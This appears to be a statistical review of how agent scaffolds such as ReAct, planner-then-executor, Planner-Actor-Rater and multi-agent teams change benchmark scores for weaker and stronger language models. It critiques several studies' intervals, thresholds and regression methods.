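When planner-then-executor replaced ReAct, Haiku fell from 31.4% to 24.5% and Opus rose from 55.8% to 82.4%. Opus's gain is well supported, but the interval for Haiku's change includes zero, so the data don't establish that the switch hurt Haiku. They do support the weaker claim that it helped Opus more, because even a gain of 2.6 points for Haiku, the top of its interval, would be smaller than Opus's estimated gain on all four scales.

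The evidence for opposite effects is stronger on Level 1, where replacing ReAct with planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 22.5 points and raised Sonnet's by 13.4, and neither interval includes zero. But when all runs are included, Sonnet's gain shrinks to 6.9 points and its interval includes zero.

These comparisons still involve ReAct, which had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, so comparing them is cleaner. Replacing Planner-Actor-Rater with planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 26.2 points and raised Gemini's by 10.9, and both intervals exclude zero. The fault didn't affect Gemini, and Haiku still lost 20.2 points when every run was counted. Because the two effects have opposite signs, no order-preserving scale can make them equal.

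Haiku lost a similar amount on Level 1, but Gemini gained only 1.3 points there, which could easily be chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for Haiku's loss than for Gemini's gain.

The direction of the interaction depends on which scaffold is the baseline. All four stronger models gained more than Haiku when moved from ReAct to planner-then-executor. When moved from planner-then-executor to Planner-Actor-Rater, Haiku gained 26.2 points and Gemini lost 10.9. The same experiment can therefore support both claims about scaffolds. A weak model may do badly when it has to write a full plan in advance and follow it, and benefit more when a rater can make it try again.

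Starace offers some evidence about why the structured scaffolds helped. On Level 2, agents that hit a tool error went on to answer correctly 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor, averaged across models. But the 57% includes only one attempt by Haiku and none by Gemini, which hit no tool errors in that scaffold. Opus recovered 29% of the time with either ReAct or Planner-Actor-Rater, so better recovery from tool errors doesn't explain its large gain.

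### What dropping the faulty runs does

The fault occurred when an agent tried to fetch a web page and Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own software library couldn't read. It ended 314 attempts, all with Anthropic models in the two structured scaffolds.

The fault affected about one in six Level 2 attempts by each Anthropic model under Planner-Actor-Rater, so it doesn't explain why Opus gained more than Haiku. It matters more for comparisons with Gemini and GPT-5.5, which lost no attempts to it.

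Counting the faulty attempts as failures understates the structured scaffolds' scores, because some of those attempts would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out probably overstates the scores, because the fault tended to occur in long runs, after the software had removed older web results from the model's history. Long runs are more common on hard questions, and the ReAct scores still include every attempt at those questions. This bias may be moderate, since 242 of the 314 faults came in the third round of attempts and many of the affected questions still had results from earlier rounds.

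If we assume that the faulty attempts would have succeeded half as often as the others, Planner-Actor-Rater's gain over ReAct on Level 2 would be 15.3 points for Haiku, 15.9 for Sonnet and 20.9 for Opus. Opus's gain would still be larger than Haiku's, by 5.7 points instead of 8.6.

Thirteen of the excluded Haiku attempts under Planner-Actor-Rater had already failed once because the text became too long for the model. The fault occurred when Starace reran them. At least one of these attempts was on Level 1. If the other 12 were all on Level 2 and counted as failures, Haiku's gain would fall from 19.3 points to 16.6, which would widen Opus's lead.

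### Search tools, reasoning and file tasks

In the fault-free runs on Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater significantly helped all three Anthropic models but neither of the other two. Starace concludes that which company made a model mattered more than how capable the model was. However, each model used its own provider's search tool, so part of the difference may come from search quality.

The models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before acting, although Starace reports that reasoning was off for every model. This is possible for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* documentation lists "none" as an option, though the default is medium effort. Starace's report is harder to reconcile with Google's *Gemini 3 开发者指南*, the Chinese version of its developer guide. The guide says that Gemini 3 models use high reasoning by default, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't support "minimal", the setting closest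 to no reasoning.

Gemini's token counts don't show whether it was reasoning. On Level 2, its reported total exceeded the sum of the listed categories by about 4,500 to 6,700 tokens per attempt. Starace attributes the excess to Google's search tool, but hidden reasoning could also explain it. If Gemini was reasoning while the Claude models were not, it may already have been doing some of the planning and checking that the scaffold adds. That would raise its ReAct score and shrink its gain from the scaffold for reasons unrelated to capability.

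If reasoning was off for every model, the results may not apply to normal use. Strong models often run with reasoning on, and a separate planner or rater might then help less.

Starace also predicted that planner-then-executor would do especially well on questions with attached documents, such as spreadsheets and PDFs. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level supported this, and that result disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. But there were only 10 such questions on Level 2 and 6 on Level 1, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% on the Level 2 ones with ReAct.

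Gemini counts as evidence against the prediction, but the published differences imply that, with planner-then-executor, it failed only one of 30 attempts at the Level 2 document questions. It gained about 19 points on the other questions and had no room for a similar gain on the document questions.

Starace gives the opposite explanation for Haiku, that it was near the floor on documents and handled them badly in general. The published differences suggest that Haiku could handle many of these documents and that its low scores came from the scaffold or its tools. On Level 2, Haiku solved 9 of 30 document attempts with planner-then-executor (30%), while the differences imply that it solved 20 of 30 with ReAct (67%). On Level 1, it solved 3 of 18 with planner-then-executor and an implied 13 of 18 with ReAct. Planner-then-executor may have done worse because the planner had to write its plan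 without opening the file.

### How precisely 86 questions can measure an interaction

A success rate p measured on n questions, with one attempt each, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5.4 points for a score near 50% on 86 questions. If four such scores are independent, the difference between two gains has twice that standard error, 10.8 points, and its 95% interval extends about 21 points in each direction. An experiment this imprecise would usually fail to detect an interaction of 10 points.

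Using the same questions for all four scores improves precision because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. If each score came from different questions, one set might happen to be easier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and basing the standard error on how much those differences vary. For an interaction, the difference on each question is the strong model's gain minus the weak model's. The standard error of the interaction is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions.

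*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that pairing roughly halves the variance of a difference between two models on many benchmarks. If the same is true of each scaffold gain, the standard error of the interaction falls from 10.8 points to 7.6. Wang also found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so repeating each question can reduce the standard error a lot.

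The table gives standard errors of the interaction, in percentage points. It extends a simple example of Miller's to four scores. It assumes that a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, and that these chances have a correlation of 0.5 between any two combinations of model and scaffold.

| | 1 attempt per question | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
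| Four separate sets of 86 questions | 10.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| The same 86 questions for all four scores | 9.8 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Pairing helps more when the scores are more closely correlated across questions. The standard error of about 6 points for Opus and Haiku is slightly smaller than the 6.7 in the table. Starace calculated intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all the attempts at each one together. Treating the 258 attempts as 258 different questions would make the results look too precise.

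Starace's intervals account for the pairing of scaffolds within each model, but not the pairing of gains between models. If Planner-Actor-Rater helped Opus and Haiku on the same questions, the true standard error of the interaction is below 6 points. The 8.6-point lead would be statistically significant if the two models' estimated gains had a correlation of about 0.46 or more. Anyone with the question-by-question results can calculate that correlation.

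Without that extra pairing, an experiment would need about 320 questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point interaction, and about 950 to detect one of 5 points. More attempts at the same 86 questions would reduce the standard error, but in the example based on Miller's assumptions, even unlimited attempts would leave it at 4.4 points.

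## Other studies comparing the scaffold gains of weak and strong models

Starace ran every model in the same hand-written scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, strong AI models instead wrote separate scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker of the two, gained more on 3,900 questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

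The matched comparison put equal effort into building scaffolds for both targets. Five builder models each wrote three scaffolds for each target, using the same coding program and 195 sample questions with answers. The baseline was a single call to the target with a plain prompt.

| | Success rate | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Failures removed | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of five builders | 48.8% → 75.7% | 26.9 points | 1.55 | 52.5% | 1.18 |
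| Gemini-3.5-flash, average of five builders | 76.1% → 87.1% | 11.0 points | 1.15 | 46.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best scaffold | 48.8% → 91.2% | 42.4 points | 1.87 | 82.8% | 2.39 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash, best scaffold | 76.1% → 93.9% | 17.8 points | 1.23 | 74.5% | 1.58 |

The averages are fairer than the best scores, because GPT-5.4-mini's best scaffold came from 57 attempts and Gemini's from 15. (The 75.7% is the mean of the five builders' scores. The paper's text gives 75.0%, which doesn't change the order.) GPT-5.4-mini gained more on all four scales, but its lead in the share of failures removed is small and depends on the builder. The two targets were almost level with scaffolds by Claude Opus 4.7, at 69% and 68%, but the stronger target was ahead with scaffolds by Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 50% to 44%.

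Most of the difference in points comes from how many wrong answers each model had to correct. The best scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini corrected about 88% of the model's wrong answers and made about 5% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, Gemini would have gained 18.6 points across the 3,900 questions, close to the 18.2 it gained with its own best scaffold.

### When fixed code answers the questions

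The average scores on each benchmark show where the two targets differed.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |

On BigToM, both models started near 50%, about the score expected from guessing on its two-option questions, and Gemini gained slightly more. On MuMA-ToM, Gemini had almost no room to improve. The best evidence that the weaker model gained more comes from Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes. The weaker model's score rose there while Gemini's fell, even though Gemini's 82% baseline left plenty of room for a gain.

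But many scaffolds answered questions with ordinary code, without using the target model's judgement. Among the GPT-5.4-mini scaffolds that recorded how they produced each answer, code or fixed rules handled about 94% of BigToM questions, 51% of Hi-ToM, 44% of MMToM-QA and 36% of MuMA-ToM. One scaffold written by Opus 4.7 handled practically every question this way and scored 87.9%. It should score about the same with Gemini as the target, so GPT-5.4-mini would appear to gain 39 points and Gemini 12, even though code produced practically all the answers in both cases.

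Fixed code can also help a weak model and hurt a strong one. If code gets 75% of questions right, it raises the score of a model that got 57% and lowers the score of one that got 82%. The Hi-ToM result may have little to do with how well each model uses a scaffold. Code can't be the whole explanation, because the builders relied on it less for Gemini. On MuMA-ToM, for example, 73% of Gemini's scaffolds left the answers entirely to the model, compared with 40% of GPT-5.4-mini's in the matched runs.

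Across all builders, benchmarks and targets, gains correlated at 0.75 with the room left above the baseline. *AI4AI at Test-Time* calls this a "headroom law" and suggests that scaffolds recover abilities a model has but doesn't reliably use. However, the gain is the new score minus the baseline, and the room is 100% minus the baseline, so a low baseline increases both. The correlation would be 0.71 even if the new scores were unrelated to the baselines and varied as much as the baselines did, a pattern that code that ignored the model could produce.

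### Teams of agents and the 45% threshold

A multi-agent scaffold runs several copies of a model that share the work or check one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four multi-agent designs with a single-agent design. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. Every design had the same task prompts, tools and computing budget, and nobody tuned the prompts to individual models.

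They concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. The table gives the average score across models for a single agent and for the best kind of team on each benchmark.

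| | Single agent | Best team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 points |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 points |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 points |
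| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 points |

A ceiling doesn't explain these results, because it can shrink a gain to nothing but can't turn it into a loss of 22 points. On SWE-bench Verified, single agents also scored about 31 points below the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit.

But the table mostly compares tasks, so it doesn't show whether strong models gain less than weak ones. Teams helped slightly on Workbench, which had the highest baseline, and barely helped on Terminal-Bench, which had one of the lowest. Kim and colleagues point out that financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, so extra agents mostly repeat work.

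Their statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. They fitted a regression that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of agents, the single-agent score and other features. The product of the single-agent score and the number of agents measures whether teams help less as the single agent improves. This term was significant when the regression treated all 260 results as independent (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

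Kim and colleagues write that the saturation effect survives this correction, citing another p-value of 0.004. But that p-value is for the single-agent score by itself, whose positive coefficient means that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better. It doesn't show that the benefit of a team shrinks on those tasks. A related term did survive the correction (p = 0.030), suggesting that the designs most prone to spreading errors do relatively worse where single agents do well.

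The threshold correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each score came from only 20 tasks, and the prediction and the gain both depended on the single-agent score, so chance alone can make the threshold look accurate. For example, suppose a model's true success rate is 45% with every design. If the scores vary independently, the best of four team scores will average about 56%. The best team will then usually seem to help if the single agent happens to score 35%, and to hurt if it happens to score 65%.

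### A threshold without any difference in skill

A team can help weak models and hurt strong ones even if it affects every answer by the same rule. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, considers agents that discuss a question in rounds. Each round corrects a fixed share r of wrong answers and spoils a fixed share b of right ones. An agent's accuracy p then changes by:

change = (1 − p) × r − p × b

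The change is positive when p is below r/(r + b) and negative when p is above it. If r is 18% and b is 22%, the threshold is 45%, so a model at 20% gains 10 points and one at 70% loses 10. Any order-preserving scale would still show a gain for the weak model and a loss for the strong one. The strong model is no worse at using the discussion, but it has more right answers to lose.

The measured gain also depends on whether the baseline uses about as much computation as the scaffold. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined a study in which a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five agents' first answers 74.7%. The debate scored 4.5 points above the single run but 3.1 below the vote. If a study compared the debate with the vote for a strong model but with a single run for a weak one, the debate would appear to help the weak model more, even if it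 affected both equally.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Gemini 3.0 Pro started below GPT-5.2 and finished above it, so it gained more on every order-preserving scale. But their gains differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 10 if the scores are independent. All three models also have the same score on a general capability index, so the results compare low and high baselines more than weak and strong models.

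### Smaller and larger models from the same company

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences in training that complicate these results. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a preregistered test of the 45% rule with a smaller and a larger model from each of three families:

- GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini
- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash
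- Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

The agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In each team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third interpreted company policy. Each team could produce up to four times a reference amount of output text, which Yang and Shi based on how much the single agent used.

For each type of company, they also measured a model's ability on the other types, so that the same noisy score wasn't both the measure of ability and the baseline for the gain. The team's gain fell by an estimated 4.1 points for every 10-point rise in ability. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.1 points to a rise of 6.8, so they couldn't tell whether stronger models gain less.

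It did find that this team was usually worse than a single agent. The team lost in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. Its average score was 28 points lower in the main analysis. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When the limit on output was removed, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the single agent's typical use.

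Scores have a floor at zero, so a model that starts at 20% can't lose 28 points. Stronger models may therefore show larger losses only because they start with higher scores. The agent team also had a design fault. Its planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it failed to follow the order exactly about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a repair but didn't rerun the full experiment with it, so a better team might have produced a different pattern.

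*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* also compared models of different sizes, using a cooking game that requires cooperation. Larger models did better when they had clear instructions on how to cooperate, but without the instructions, performance no longer rose consistently with size. This suggests that the instructions helped larger models more. However, if every model scored close to zero without instructions, the floor could have hidden existing differences between them.

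*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on mazes, with and without seven tutorial mazes beforehand. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both of its reasoning settings. They raised Sol's scores at one setting and had small, mixed effects at the other. If those changes are larger than the noise, the tutorials had opposite effects on the two models, and no rescaling of the scores can remove that difference. This is only indirect evidence about scaffold gains, because the tutorials gave the agents more experience but didn't change the scaffold.

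In the same study, an agent with controls designed for ARC-AGI-3 outscored a general-purpose agent on that benchmark even when both used Sol, so the stronger model still benefited from the specialised scaffold. One part of that scaffold, a script that restarted the game after a loss, recovered roughly 34% to 60% of the gap between the agents, even though the general-purpose agent had already received the same information about restarting.

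### Gains and losses on one leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues used results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to measure, in log-odds, the effect of replacing the leaderboard's generalist scaffold with a specialist one. Results on GAIA were mixed. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that prompts the model to debug its own code made every model they compared more accurate and cheaper to run.

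Even a scaffold that helps every model may help some much more than others. Gundlach and colleagues average the changes for each benchmark without grouping them by model strength, so their main results don't show whether strong models gained more on either one.

They also compared how the models ranked under different scaffolds. The order changed substantially on most benchmarks but stayed much the same on SciCode, another set of scientific programming problems. Changes in rank don't depend on the score scale, so they are better evidence of an interaction than unequal log-odds gains, unless the models' scores were so close that chance could have swapped them.

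The comparison doesn't fully equalise effort, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some specialist scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely. For some models they had two runs, one at a high reasoning setting and one with no setting specified, and they usually kept the more accurate run. Picking the higher score adds selection noise for those models and can distort the gain if a model had two runs with one scaffold and only one with the other.

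They suggest, explicitly as speculation, that scaffolds will favour expensive models. They think scaffolds may complement spending on computing, and that good scaffolds will become expensive to develop and run. They also expect companies to benefit from designing a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic could with Claude and Claude Code.

Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. This fits the last argument, but Claude Code might also be a good scaffold for any company's models.

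### Similar scores at very different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found much smaller differences in accuracy. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source coding scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, scores in any two scaffolds differed by no more than 8 points. Tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

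Two models and three pairs of scaffolds gave six comparisons, and only the largest difference had a 95% interval that excluded zero. If the comparisons were independent and no scaffold had any effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of at least one such interval. With only 50 tasks, an 8-point difference is four tasks, so the experiment could easily miss an interaction of 5 or 10 points.

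Each scaffold also had its own pattern of failures, which was similar for both models. Goose failed mostly through reasoning errors, while OpenCode often ran out of time after idling. OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at checking its work or to reach its turn limit. This suggests that the scaffolds affected the two models similarly, but a much weaker or stronger model might respond differently.

### Why estimates of the scaffold's importance conflict

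Gundlach and colleagues report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. In Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. According to Rodionov, the Exgentic results for closed models show the reverse, with the choice of model explaining more variation than the choice of design, although the design still matters for any given model.

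Exgentic compared general-purpose scaffolds without adapting them to each benchmark. Most of the leaderboard's scaffolds are specialized, and Gundlach and colleagues compared these with a general-purpose one. Adding a few very good or very bad scaffolds to a study increases the share of the variation due to scaffolds, and adding a wider range of models increases the share due to models.

Gundlach and colleagues also controlled for price. They first predicted each log-odds score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added either the model or the scaffold. An invented example shows how much this matters. The strong model scores 60% and the weak one 40% with either scaffold, but the strong model costs ten times as much as the weak one, and scaffold B costs ten times as much as scaffold A.

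| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40%, costs $1 | 40%, costs $10 |
| Strong model | 60%, costs $10 | 60%, costs $100 |

Without a control for cost, the model explains all the variation in scores and the scaffold explains none. With the control, the logarithm of cost explains half the variation, and adding either the model or the scaffold explains the rest. The scaffold appears to matter as much as the model because the model can be identified from the cost and scaffold together. For example, a $10 run with scaffold A must have used the strong model.

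Real data will be less extreme, but Vats and Golev found a 40-fold range in token use with similar scores, so cost can vary greatly without much change in accuracy. When price is controlled for, the scaffold's share reflects efficiency as well as accuracy. That share is useful to a buyer who wants the best result at a given cost, but it doesn't measure how much scaffolds change scores.

The structure of the leaderboard may also favour scaffolds over models in the regression. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can estimate each one's effect on its own benchmark. But it estimates a single effect for each model across all benchmarks, even if the model is much better at some kinds of work than others.

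Neither share measures how much a scaffold's effect differs between models. Suppose a new scaffold raises a strong model from 60% to 70% and lowers a weak one from 40% to 30%. The model then explains 90% of the variation across the four scores, the interaction explains 10%, and the scaffold explains none, even though changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 10 points.
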